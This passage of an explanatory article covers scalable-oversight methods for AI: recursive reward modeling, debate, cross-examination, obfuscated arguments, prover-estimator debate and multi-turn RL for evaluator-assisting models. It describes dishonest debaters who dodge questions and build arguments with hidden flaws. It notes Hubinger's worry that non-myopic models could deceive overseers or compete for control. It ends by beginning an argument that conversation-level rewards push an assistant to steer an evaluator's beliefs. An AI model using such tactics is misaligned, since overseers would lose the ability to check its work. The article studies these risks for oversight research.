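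An evaluator in this arrangement needs to give only two scores per conversation, one for the help and one for the patch. Leike and colleagues count this as an advantage of reward modeling because the RL algorithm, rather than the user, has to work out which actions led to a good result. If the engineer knows which message helped, she can give intermediate rewards as hints.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the link between the two training problems fairly directly. A weaker model judges a stronger model's answers, and the paper tests whether debate leads to better reward labels than seeing the answer alone or using consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. This is closer to the worker's training than testing whether debate helps a person find the right answer, because the worker would learn from the reward labels.

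Christiano's 2016 ALBA proposal, when extended to sequences of decisions, put long-term planning in the learner rather than in the system that evaluates it. The learner may act strategically within an episode, for instance by making an early choice that helps only several steps later. The evaluating system keeps only written notes between queries. In the pharmacy example, the worker could plan a patch over many steps, while each copy of a model helping the engineer would start fresh and read the notes left by earlier copies. A person could read those notes too, so they are easier to inspect than anything a model might carry between messages inside its network. The assistant "you can interact with" in the 2019 remark instead puts sequential learning in the evaluating system.

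### Whether this is recursive reward modeling

Shah asked Christiano this question in the 2019 thread. In his next comment, Christiano explained how he uses the term "RL", but no public copy of the thread contains an answer to Shah's question.

The paper on recursive reward modeling offers some support for Shah's reading. The caption of its diagram describes the previous agent as one that "interacts with the user" to help evaluate the next. The paper also lists solving subproblems that the user has split off as a form of help, which suggests at least some back-and-forth. But Jan Leike, the paper's first author, has also explained the method with a much simpler case, in which one agent proposes a plan and another points out the plan's largest weakness for the person to consider. The assisting agent sends a single message, so its training could be a contextual bandit problem.

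Recursive reward modeling therefore specifies who helps whom and where the rewards come from, but not the number of messages. An assistant can take part in it by writing one paragraph about the pharmacy patch or by answering six follow-up questions. An interactive assistant that learned entirely by imitation, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did, would not by itself count as recursive reward modeling, because no reward model would be training it.

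Hubinger makes a distinction similar to Christiano's, but between two training methods. His approval-based amplification is essentially the RL version of iterated amplification in William_S's post. Its single-step reward suits a myopic learner, one that does not consider the later consequences of its outputs. Hubinger treats recursive reward modeling as non-myopic. It could solve credit assignment problems that approval-based amplification cannot, and learn long-term strategies that short-term approval would not reward.

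This comparison concerns the learner's own task and does not determine how long the evaluator talks to her assistant. In both methods, the person could ask the model one question or twenty. The two issues are linked because Hubinger presents the worker and the assistant as the same model at different points in training, although he notes that recursive reward modeling also allows separate models. If one model plays both roles and learns to plan ahead while writing patches, it could also plan ahead when advising the engineer.

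Hubinger thinks that the longer horizon could also make the model considerably harder to check. He hopes that an overseer could rule out deception by verifying that a model is myopic. With a non-myopic reward, the overseer could no longer require the model to treat each step separately, but might still require it to ignore everything beyond the current episode. The engineer's assistant, for example, would plan freely up to her verdict but give no weight to how the verdict later affects the worker. This could be harder to verify because it may be a less natural way for a model to behave. Hubinger warns that if the models did care about what happens beyond their own episodes, and valued the final output differently, they could compete for control of the whole system.

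## What follow-up questions let an evaluator check

A conversation can help the evaluator because she can choose each question based on the last answer, and because the assistant can plan its answers as a series. Only the planning requires an assistant trained over whole conversations.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose a worker submits a calculation of 1,024 steps, each of which turns one intermediate result into the next. The engineer checking it knows that the final result is wrong, and that every result from the first mistake on is wrong. An honest assistant can tell her whether any given result is correct. She first asks about result 512. If it is correct, the first mistake is in the second half of the calculation. Otherwise, it is in the first half. Each answer halves the range, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so she can find the first mistake with ten questions.

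If she had to write down all her questions before hearing any answers, she would need 1,023. She can tell a first mistake at step 300 from one at step 301 only by asking about result 300, since every other result is either right in both cases or wrong in both. For the same reason, she has to ask about every other result except the last, which she already knows is wrong. With two batches, she could ask 31 questions to find the block of 32 steps that contains the first mistake and 31 more to find the step within it, or 62 in total.

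The saving depends on what the evaluator is allowed to ask. A sufficiently capable and honest assistant could tell her where the first mistake is. Halving is useful when the assistant can judge one result but cannot review the whole calculation, or when she wants answers small enough to check. Halving also needs every answer to be right. If each answer is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer raises that to 93%, but takes 30 questions.

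The engineer can do all of this with a single-question assistant that has no memory, by putting each question to a fresh copy and keeping track of the remaining range herself.

### Planning several answers

Other kinds of help become useful only later in the conversation. For example, if the engineer asks whether the pharmacy patch's caching is "safe", the assistant could ask whether she is worried about outdated prices or about customers seeing each other's pages.

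An interactive assistant can also correct a misunderstanding. If the engineer asks how the login check protects the stored pages, she evidently believes it does. An assistant that remembers the conversation can work out where she got this idea and correct it, while a fresh copy might just describe the login check. The assistant may also need to explain cache keys before it can explain the leak, and the first explanation may look like a digression when she reads it.

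The evaluator could paste the whole transcript into a question to a fresh copy of the assistant, which would then have the same information. But one-step training would reward the copy for asking her a question or preparing for later steps only if she anticipated the later benefit when she rated the response.

### Why predictable questions add nothing

The assistant in these examples was honest, but complexity theorists have studied what a questioner can check when the other party may lie. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. Like the engineer, the verifier has limited time and no reason to trust the prover. Her limit is polynomial time, which means the number of steps she takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true claim, and no prover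 may convince her of a false one, except with a tiny probability.

If the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it without randomness, the claims the verifier can check form the class NP. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick.

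Letting this verifier ask questions does not enlarge the class of problems she can check. A prover who knows the verifier's rule for choosing questions can work out which question each answer will trigger, and so can write out the entire conversation in advance. The verifier reads the script, confirms that she would have asked those questions, and reaches the same verdict as if she had asked them herself. Similarly, in the halving search, an assistant that knew the engineer always asked about the midpoint could send her all ten answers in one message.

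### What random questions add

Random questions can help a verifier check a prover's claim. Suppose the prover claims that no relabeling of the points would turn one network of points and lines into another. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is below one in a million.

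*Lecture Notes 22*, from a course on complexity theory, dates the interactive proof for this problem to 1987. Other results that year suggested that interactive proofs might be little more powerful than written ones. Three breakthroughs followed between 27 November and 26 December 1989, the last of which was Adi Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE (Shamir, 1992). IP is the class of claims that a verifier can check through conversation and random questions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and problems such as working out who wins a board game of limited length. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, but most researchers expect it to be.

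Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, explain a protocol from this period that shows how random questions trap a liar. The prover makes a claim about the sum of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones. Take

h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂,

which equals 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations add up to 3, but a lying prover claims 4.

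The verifier asks the prover to add up the cases x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and send the resulting formula in x₁. The formula's values at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 must add up to the claimed total. The true formula, x₁ + 1, gives 1 + 2 = 3, so a lying prover has to send a different one, such as 2x₁ + 1. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. The false formula gives 75 at 37, while the true value is 38. She sets x₁ to 37 and repeats the procedure for x₂.

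| Round | True formula | Liar's formula | Sum at 0 and 1 | Random number | Liar's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | 2x + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 37 | 75 | 38 |
| 2 | 37 − 36x | 74 − 73x | 74 + 1 = 75 | 5 | −291 | −143 |

At the end, she computes h(37, 5) = −143 herself and catches the lie. Each of the liar's formulas passed the check on its sum, but the false total forced the liar to defend a false value in the next round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where the liar's line meets the true one and letting the lie through, or about 2% over both rounds. She can make this risk as small as she likes by drawing from a larger range.

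The verifier could easily have added up four cases herself. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion cases, but the protocol would take only 30 rounds. The protocol would fail if the liar could predict the verifier's numbers. If the liar had known she would pick 37, it could have sent a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and whose value at 37 is the true 38. It could then have answered honestly from then on.

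### A prover that cannot adjust its story

A verifier can check even more if the prover's answers cannot depend on her earlier questions. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare this to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Innocent suspects benefit because their matching stories are more convincing when they can't communicate. Fortnow and colleagues proved that questioning several isolated provers is exactly as powerful as questioning one prover that must fix its answer to every possible question in advance.

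They also showed that everything checkable in this way lies within NEXP, a class that includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. Babai and colleagues then proved that the verifier can check every claim in NEXP. Unlike PSPACE, NEXP is known to be larger than NP. Babai and colleagues attribute the apparent gain over PSPACE to the "seemingly slight difference" between a prover that can adapt and one that cannot.

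The verifier can enforce this with two provers. She puts all her questions to one of them, then picks one at random and puts it to the other, which has not heard the rest. If there are ten questions and the first prover has adjusted at least one answer to suit what came before, the two provers' answers will differ at least one time in ten. After 100 repetitions, the lying provers' chance of going undetected is below 1 in 30,000.

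An assistant without memory can therefore be easier to catch out than one that holds a conversation, although memory also helps an honest assistant explain things. If an interactive assistant has already told the engineer that the patch's caching is safe, it can fit its later answers to that claim. A fresh copy, asked only which label the code gives to a stored order page, doesn't know which claim its answer would have to support. The theorem covers every possible set of fixed answers, so it still applies if the copies share false beliefs or a strategy for lying. But the question must not reveal what the engineer asked earlier.

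### From quantifiers to debate

The formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which Leike and colleagues used for a worker's output x and an assistant's response y, belongs to the same theory. Each further agent in their chain adds a quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for all". Such a formula can be read as a game in which one player tries to make φ true and the other tries to make it false. If the number of moves may grow with the problem, these games capture PSPACE. In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) describe Shamir's theorem in these terms, as showing that a questioner who makes random choices can verify as much as a clever opponent can.

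Leike and colleagues took the analogy from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge. If both systems play perfectly and the judge is limited to polynomial time, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, while a judge who evaluates answers directly can settle only those in NP.

Leike and colleagues note that most researchers believe P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP, which supports the idea that evaluating is often easier than producing. They also suggest that recursive reward modeling might cover a very wide range of tasks, because almost every formal statement in mathematics needs only finitely many alternating quantifiers. This second argument is weaker because the objects in a mathematical statement can be arbitrarily large, whereas the comparison with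 NP requires an x and y that the evaluator has time to read.

### Cross-examination

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in place of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that one debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates missed this goal even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, partly because the dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them.

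Making the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time also exposed the problem of ambiguity. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step was challenged.

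Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made the claim, so the copy doesn't know which half will be challenged. Here, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. A consistent answer shows the honest debater which half to attack, and inconsistent answers are evidence for the judge. The saved copy acts as a fixed prover, and Barnes and colleagues showed that, in theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

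Suppose each of the 1,024 intermediate results in the halving search is a million characters long. The judge cannot read all of result 512, so a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely enough to fit either half of the calculation. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask earlier copies of its opponent for single characters of that result. The dishonest debater must then either contradict itself or stick to one version of each result, in which case halving will find the wrong step.

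Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination also seemed to help in practice, but they based this on a few worked examples. Nobody can copy a human debater, so they proposed substitutes. In one, which they had not tested, a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate answers the question independently.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The results for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that dropping this assumption causes serious problems. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but if an honest debater could reliably tell which,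 they could also factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. Then claim that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

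The engineer could find a mistake among 1,024 steps because her assistant could always tell her which half contained it. Here nobody can tell which half contains the false claim, so ten follow-up questions lead to one claim that is almost certainly true. A judge would have to check 922 of the claims to have a 90% chance of finding the false one. An honest argument can look much the same, because it can also have many steps, no visible error, and a conclusion that fails if any step is wrong.

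Such obfuscated arguments also arise outside cryptography. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence is limited, though. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in MA, the class of claims that a verifier using random numbers can check from a single written proof. In terms of the analogy, conversation then adds almost nothing to what the judge could check from a written proof. Debate could still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided person but short compared with the computation available in training. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because a person may break a question into subquestions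 that the model cannot answer.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Repetition protects the verifiers in these theorems against bad luck, but it doesn't help a human engineer who misreads the same line of code every time. The random questions in the summation example work because two different straight lines have different values at almost every point, so one false total leads to false values almost everywhere. But a patch with one bad line of code behaves like a good patch in almost every test, so random questions about it will mostly get true and reassuring answers. Nobody knows how to spread a small flaw across the whole answer, as the summation example does, for a claim such as "this patch keeps prescriptions private".

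Trained models are not ideal provers either. The theorems concern what the best possible strategy can achieve, and training may not find that strategy.

### Replies to the obfuscation problem

The simplest remedy is to make the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check, as an earlier protocol called doubly-efficient debate does. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. For a coding system, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

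*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it is right about the direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

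Suppose a dishonest prover uses the argument with 1,024 small claims. At each split, the estimator can divide the probability of an error equally, so that after ten splits each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator's probability is wrong by only 1/1,024 and the prover earns almost nothing. In the pharmacy example, an estimator could give a low probability to the claim that customers never see each other's pages without finding the caching error, because every test logs in only one customer. An honest prover would then have to supply better tests.

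This freedom to doubt also threatens correct arguments, so the honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument needs all q of its subclaims, ρ is q. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, which makes it less useful but doesn't make it accept false ones.

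The protocol can require a lot of computation. After d levels of splitting, the main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The estimator must keep a dishonest prover's gains below that, and the computation needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted gain. In the 1,024-step calculation, where ρ is 2 and d is 10, the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. Its inverse square is about 4 million, so checking every step would take less computation. The protocol saves work mainly when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

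In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study whether neural networks can learn such protocols. A trusted verifier with limited computing power learns how to question stronger, untrusted provers. They compare several protocols in theory and test them on two tasks: a toy problem of deciding whether two graphs (points joined by lines) have the same structure, and checking code with large language models. The code task is similar to the engineer's review of the patch, except that a model trained for the task asks the questions.

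## What it costs to train an assistant over whole conversations

Follow-up questions help an evaluator only if the assistant has learned to answer them well. Training it over whole conversations takes more work than training it to answer single questions. The assistant has to produce a good sequence of messages by chance before training can reinforce it, and a single verdict at the end gives little information about which message helped. Somebody also has to play the evaluator in every training conversation.

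### Stumbling on a success

Suppose the assistant sends the engineer four messages about the pharmacy patch. At each turn it chooses among three messages, only one of which is right, and she reaches the correct verdict only if it chooses the right one all four times. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

An assistant that picks at random has a 1 in 3⁴ chance of succeeding in each conversation, so its first success takes 81 conversations on average. It has a 37% chance of no successes in 81 conversations, and it needs about 240 for a 95% chance of at least one. Until the first success, every reward is 0, so REINFORCE doesn't change the assistant.

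Now suppose the engineer scores each message as it arrives and lets the conversation continue only after a correct one. The assistant needs three tries per turn on average, or about 12 scored messages for four turns. With ten turns, it would need about 30 scored messages, compared with 59,049 conversations if the engineer scored only whole conversations.

The 12 messages are a best case, because the engineer has to recognize the right message before seeing where it leads. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that people often can't do this. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but sometimes asking for missing information may be better. A rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply.

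The figure of 81 conversations is a worst case, because a pretrained language model doesn't pick messages at random. If it chose the right message 70% of the time at each turn, it would succeed in about one in four conversations.

### Dividing the credit

In the example, a conversation with three right messages and one wrong one earns the same reward of 0 as a conversation with four wrong ones, so the reward doesn't indicate which messages the assistant should keep.

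Rewards that give partial credit have a similar problem. Suppose the assistant sends six messages, and each independently has a 50% chance of helping the engineer and earning one point. The variance is 0.25 for one message's points and 1.5 for the total. If she reports only the total, the other five messages add noise, so the developers need six times as many conversations to measure how well a particular second message works.

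Developers of reward models for step-by-step reasoning face the same choice. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes two kinds. An outcome reward model learns from a single label for the final answer, which training copies onto every token of the solution. This requires little labeling but is noisy, because a good step in a failed solution counts as a failure. A process reward model learns from a separate label for each step. Those labels record whether a step is correct, but a correct step may not help reach the answer. Similarly, an assistant's message can be true but useless, such as an accurate description of the patch's variable names.

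### Why length alone is not the obstacle

At least in small problems, the number of training episodes a learner needs, such as conversations, does not have to grow in proportion to their length. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured the opposite in 2018. Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020, but their algorithm's running time grew exponentially. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) then found an efficient algorithm in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*.

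Their result concerns tabular problems, in which the learner keeps a separate record for each of S states and A actions. An episode lasts H steps, and its total reward never exceeds 1. The cap makes the comparison with a one-step problem fair, since a long episode could otherwise earn more simply by being long. To get within ε of the best possible average reward, their learner needs about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

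episodes, multiplied by logarithmic factors. The length H appears only in those factors. A contextual bandit, which is the case H = 1, already needs on the order of SA/ε² episodes. When ε is small the first term dominates, so the long problem takes hardly more episodes than the one-step problem.

The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus leads it back to the edge of what it has explored, where it tries something new.

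The result is compatible with the 81 conversations because it depends on S, the number of states the learner has to tell apart. Suppose the learner can tell from the engineer's replies whether she is still following. It then needs only five states: on track at each of the four turns, and off track. Once it has found the first two right messages, it can repeat them and experiment with the third. If it can tell nothing from her replies, every partial transcript is a separate state, and there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 of them. With ten turns there would be 29,524. The number of turns would still appear directly only in the logarithm, but S would grow exponentially with it.

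The theorem also assumes that an action taken in a given state has the same effect at every step. If the effect can change from one step to the next, the learner's cumulative loss grows by an unavoidable factor of √H. A larger gap between theory and practice is that real transcripts almost never repeat, so a language model has to generalize from similar ones, which a table of records can't do.

The usual training methods don't explore so deliberately either. Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE reinforce whatever the model happens to try, so Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) write in *Regressing the Relative Future* that one should not generally expect such methods to match the best possible policy.

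### Training language models over several turns

A common shortcut for training a chatbot on conversations is to treat everything before the last message of a stored conversation as one long question and train the chatbot only to write the last message, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Gao and colleagues point out that another model wrote the earlier messages. In use, the chatbot has to continue from its own earlier messages, including its mistakes, which were not in its training data. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift.

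The REFUEL method has the current model hold a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn. The model then writes two alternative next messages and continues the conversation to the end from each. On average, the difference between the two final rewards equals the difference in value between the two messages. Training adjusts the model's relative preference for the two messages to match the difference in rewards. The method needs no critic (a learned value function), which would use a lot of memory.

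To test REFUEL, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. A reward model scored each finished conversation. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original on 500 test prompts, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. The first three rows use REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL is based on.

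| Who wrote the earlier messages | Which turns training improved | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model (stored) | Last | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Another model (stored) | Any | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The model itself | Last | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The model itself (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Using the model's own earlier messages added about two and a half points to the average win rate, and so did training every turn. These gains are small, since a win rate from 500 comparisons has a sampling error of about two points. The shortcut in the first row produced the best opening message but the worst fifth message. The untrained 70B model averaged 61.2, so a larger model helped more than a better training method, although REFUEL won more often than the 70B model at the fourth and fifth turns.

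Lang and colleagues compared feedback on single turns with feedback on whole conversations. One small language model played a teacher, and another played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra gave the feedback in place of human raters. It compared two possible messages by their likely effect on the conversation in the single-turn version, and two finished conversations in the multi-turn version.

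With otherwise ordinary preference training, the teacher trained on whole conversations won 54.8% of 1,000 comparisons against the teacher trained on single turns, a modest advantage. A teacher trained with a new algorithm, MTPO-τ, won 72.3% against the same single-turn teacher. Most of that larger margin comes from the algorithm, since the MTPO-τ teacher also won 71.2% against the ordinary whole-conversation teacher. MTPO-τ learns from comparisons between the current teacher's own conversations instead of relying on a reward model fitted in advance.

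Lang and colleagues also tried a more careful single-turn version, which scored each message by playing the conversation out to its end. Whole-conversation training still won about 59% of comparisons scored by a smaller judge. One explanation they suggest is that an estimate of a message's value goes out of date as the model changes. In the pharmacy example, the caching message becomes more valuable once the assistant can explain the leak.

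### A critic that knows the answer

A developer can also reduce the credit problem by giving the training process information that the assistant lacks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from a vague description. The model can ask a simulated colleague for details over at most ten rounds. The reward comes only at the end and is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests.

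Their critic has access to the correct function, but the model being trained does not. The critic is trained on pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended better than the other. It learns to score each message so that the better conversation gets the higher total. The model then writes 16 candidate messages for each turn, the critic ranks them, and training favors the top half over the bottom half. This last stage needs no replies from a user.

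The table gives the percentage of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None, and no questions allowed | 6.9 |
| None, with conversation | 22.4 |
| Imitating its successful conversations | 28.2 |
| Preferring better whole conversations over worse ones | 34.4 |
| Critic that doesn't see the correct function | 31.2 |
| Critic that sees the correct function | 40.4 |

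Scoring each turn did not help by itself. Without access to the correct function, the critic did worse than a method with no critic, so the gain came from the extra information. The critic also needs data of its own. With only 3,000 training conversations, the full method did worse than comparing whole conversations. Zhou and colleagues also tried an untrained language model as the judge of each message, and found that length and format easily skewed its judgments.

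In a patch review, a list of the patch's flaws would serve the same purpose as the correct function. Developers have such a list if they planted the flaws themselves. They could then tell the critic, but not the assistant, where the caching error is. However, the assistant would learn to find planted flaws, which may be easier to find than the flaws a worker produces, or may just be different.

### An evaluator who has to reply

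For a single-question assistant, the engineer can finish her part before training starts. She rates a stored set of answers, and a reward model fitted to her ratings then scores new answers during training. A stored conversation is less useful because it contains her replies only to the messages the assistant sent, so someone still has to reply when the assistant sends a new message.

In a study of writing assistants for *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 per conversation, and a conversation took 28.4 minutes on average, including breaks. Zhou and colleagues trained on 15,000 stored programming conversations. At the same rates, using human partners for those conversations would have taken 7,100 hours and cost $150,000, and engineers who can review code charge more than crowd workers. REFUEL would also need new conversations in each round of training, because it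 learns from the current model's behavior.

Some of these methods need an evaluator who can restart from the same point in a conversation without remembering what happened the first time. REFUEL runs two continuations from the same point, which is easy when a language model plays the user, since it can read the same transcript twice. An engineer who saw one customer's prescriptions appear in another's browser during the first continuation would still know about the leak during the second. A developer could give the second continuation to another engineer, but the differences between the two people would add noise.

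Gao and colleagues tested a compromise in which no one has to reply to the model during training. They took lists of questions that people had asked in existing conversations and put them to the model in order, whatever it answered. On one set of conversations, the model trained with REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, while a model trained only on the last turn of its own conversations won 80.2%. The questions came from real people but don't depend on the model's answers, so an engineer's most useful follow-ups would be missing.

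### Simulated evaluators

Because of these costs, researchers usually have a language model play the person. Wu and colleagues call sampling several human continuations for each message "costly and impractical" and use GPT-4o-mini instead. To score a message, their method simulates three continuations of up to two more turns and averages the results. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

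Even the smallest experiment would have been a large project with people. One training set, for document editing, contained 2,303 turns. Comparing two candidate messages at each turn, with three continuations for each, takes about 13,800 continuations. People working at the pace of the human study, in which conversations lasted at least eight turns, would need roughly 1,600 hours.

A simulated evaluator introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the assistant can either explain the caching leak in technical terms or walk the engineer through a test. The table gives the chance that each approach leads to a correct verdict.

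| Approach | Simulated engineer | Real engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical explanation | 80% | 60% |
| Guided test | 70% | 75% |

Training with the simulation favors the technical explanation. Ten times as many simulated conversations would make that preference more reliable, but the preference would still be wrong for the real engineer.

Errors in the replies also accumulate. If each simulated reply has a 95% chance of being one that the real engineer might have given, all six replies in a conversation are realistic only 74% of the time. After the first unrealistic reply, the assistant is training on a conversation that would not have happened.

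The simulators in these experiments also know too much to stand in for an evaluator. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark the simulated colleague can read the correct function, and in Wu and colleagues' editing task the simulated user has the finished document. This makes some sense when the user knows what she wants and the assistant has to find out, although Zhou and colleagues concede that real collaborators may have only a general idea. In the patch review, however, the engineer is missing something. A simulated engineer who already knows about the leak needs no help, so the simulated engineer has to overlook it for the same reasons a real one would and be persuaded by the same explanations.

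Wu and colleagues instruct their simulator to be imperfect. It should start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes such as typing the year 2099 for 2009, and possibly miss false statements if the user it plays knows little about the subject. These instructions can produce a careless user, but it is less clear that they can simulate a careful engineer who wrongly trusts a login check.

Some evidence suggests that training with a simulator carries over to people. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write documents with an AI assistant. Compared with the original model, the assistant trained on simulated conversations raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Some workers complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. But the study measured satisfaction and speed, and the engineer could be satisfied and finish quickly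 while giving the patch the wrong score.

A separate test of the same method found that the assistant also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. After training on coding conversations, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about short texts, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. If an engineer has an hour for a patch, needless questions take time she could spend reading code.

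### A reward model that questions itself

The evaluating model can also produce its own follow-up instead of waiting for a person. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called BR-RM that compares two answers in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and chooses the better one. This design is meant to keep the model from considering every criterion at once and examining none of them closely.

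For the pharmacy patch, the first turn might flag that the new cache could mix up customers, and the second would check how the cache labels stored pages. BR-RM generates both the question and the answer, so the engineer can't steer the exchange.

Each attempt in its training requires only computation, because Jiao and colleagues used stored pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. The model loses a point if its final choice disagrees with that preference, and it receives a large penalty for output in the wrong format. Both turns receive the same reward, so the credit is as coarse as in the engineer's six-message conversation. Jiao and colleagues point out that the design does not require software with explicit support for multi-turn RL.

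They report state-of-the-art results on three reward-model benchmarks. These benchmarks measure agreement with recorded preferences, so they don't test whether a second look would catch a flaw that the labelers missed.

### What has become cheaper since 2019

In the 2019 thread, Shah said RL is difficult because of credit assignment. By 2026, developers routinely used RL to train models on long tasks in which the model runs a program, reads the output and tries again. Credit assignment is still a research problem, but it no longer prevents developers from training models on tasks with many steps.

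One reason is that models now start from a much better position, succeeding often enough that even a crude method has something to reinforce. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by 2026 standards, solved 22.4% of Zhou and colleagues' programming tasks before any training on them. The random assistant in the four-turn example succeeds once in 81 attempts, or about 1.2% of the time.

The other reason is that a computer is convenient to train with. It usually replies quickly, runs all night, can return to an earlier state, and can often check the result with automated tests. Developers can then make up for noisy credit with more attempts. Before talking to the engineer, an assistant could learn a lot this way, such as how to set up two test accounts and look for leaking pages.

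An assistant can't learn from a computer which explanation will convince a person that a leak is real, or which one will mislead her. It needs replies from people, who respond no faster than they did in 2019. Zhou and colleagues gave this as their reason for training only on stored conversations. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) still uses a language model as the user.

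Developers could save most of the evaluators' time by training with simulated engineers and using real ones to check the result, but the check would still take substantial time. If real engineers reach the right verdict 60% of the time with one assistant and 75% with another, as in the example above, a study needs about 150 reviews with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At an hour per review, that is about 300 hours of engineers' time, and the developers would have to repeat the study whenever the assistant or the worker changed enough to put the result in doubt.

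## How a reward for the whole conversation changes the assistant's incentives

Training over whole conversations also changes which messages earn the assistant a reward. An assistant that receives one reward at the end can gain by influencing what the evaluator believes and asks along the way. The argument has three premises:

1. The assistant's reward depends on the evaluator's verdict or approval at the end of the conversation.
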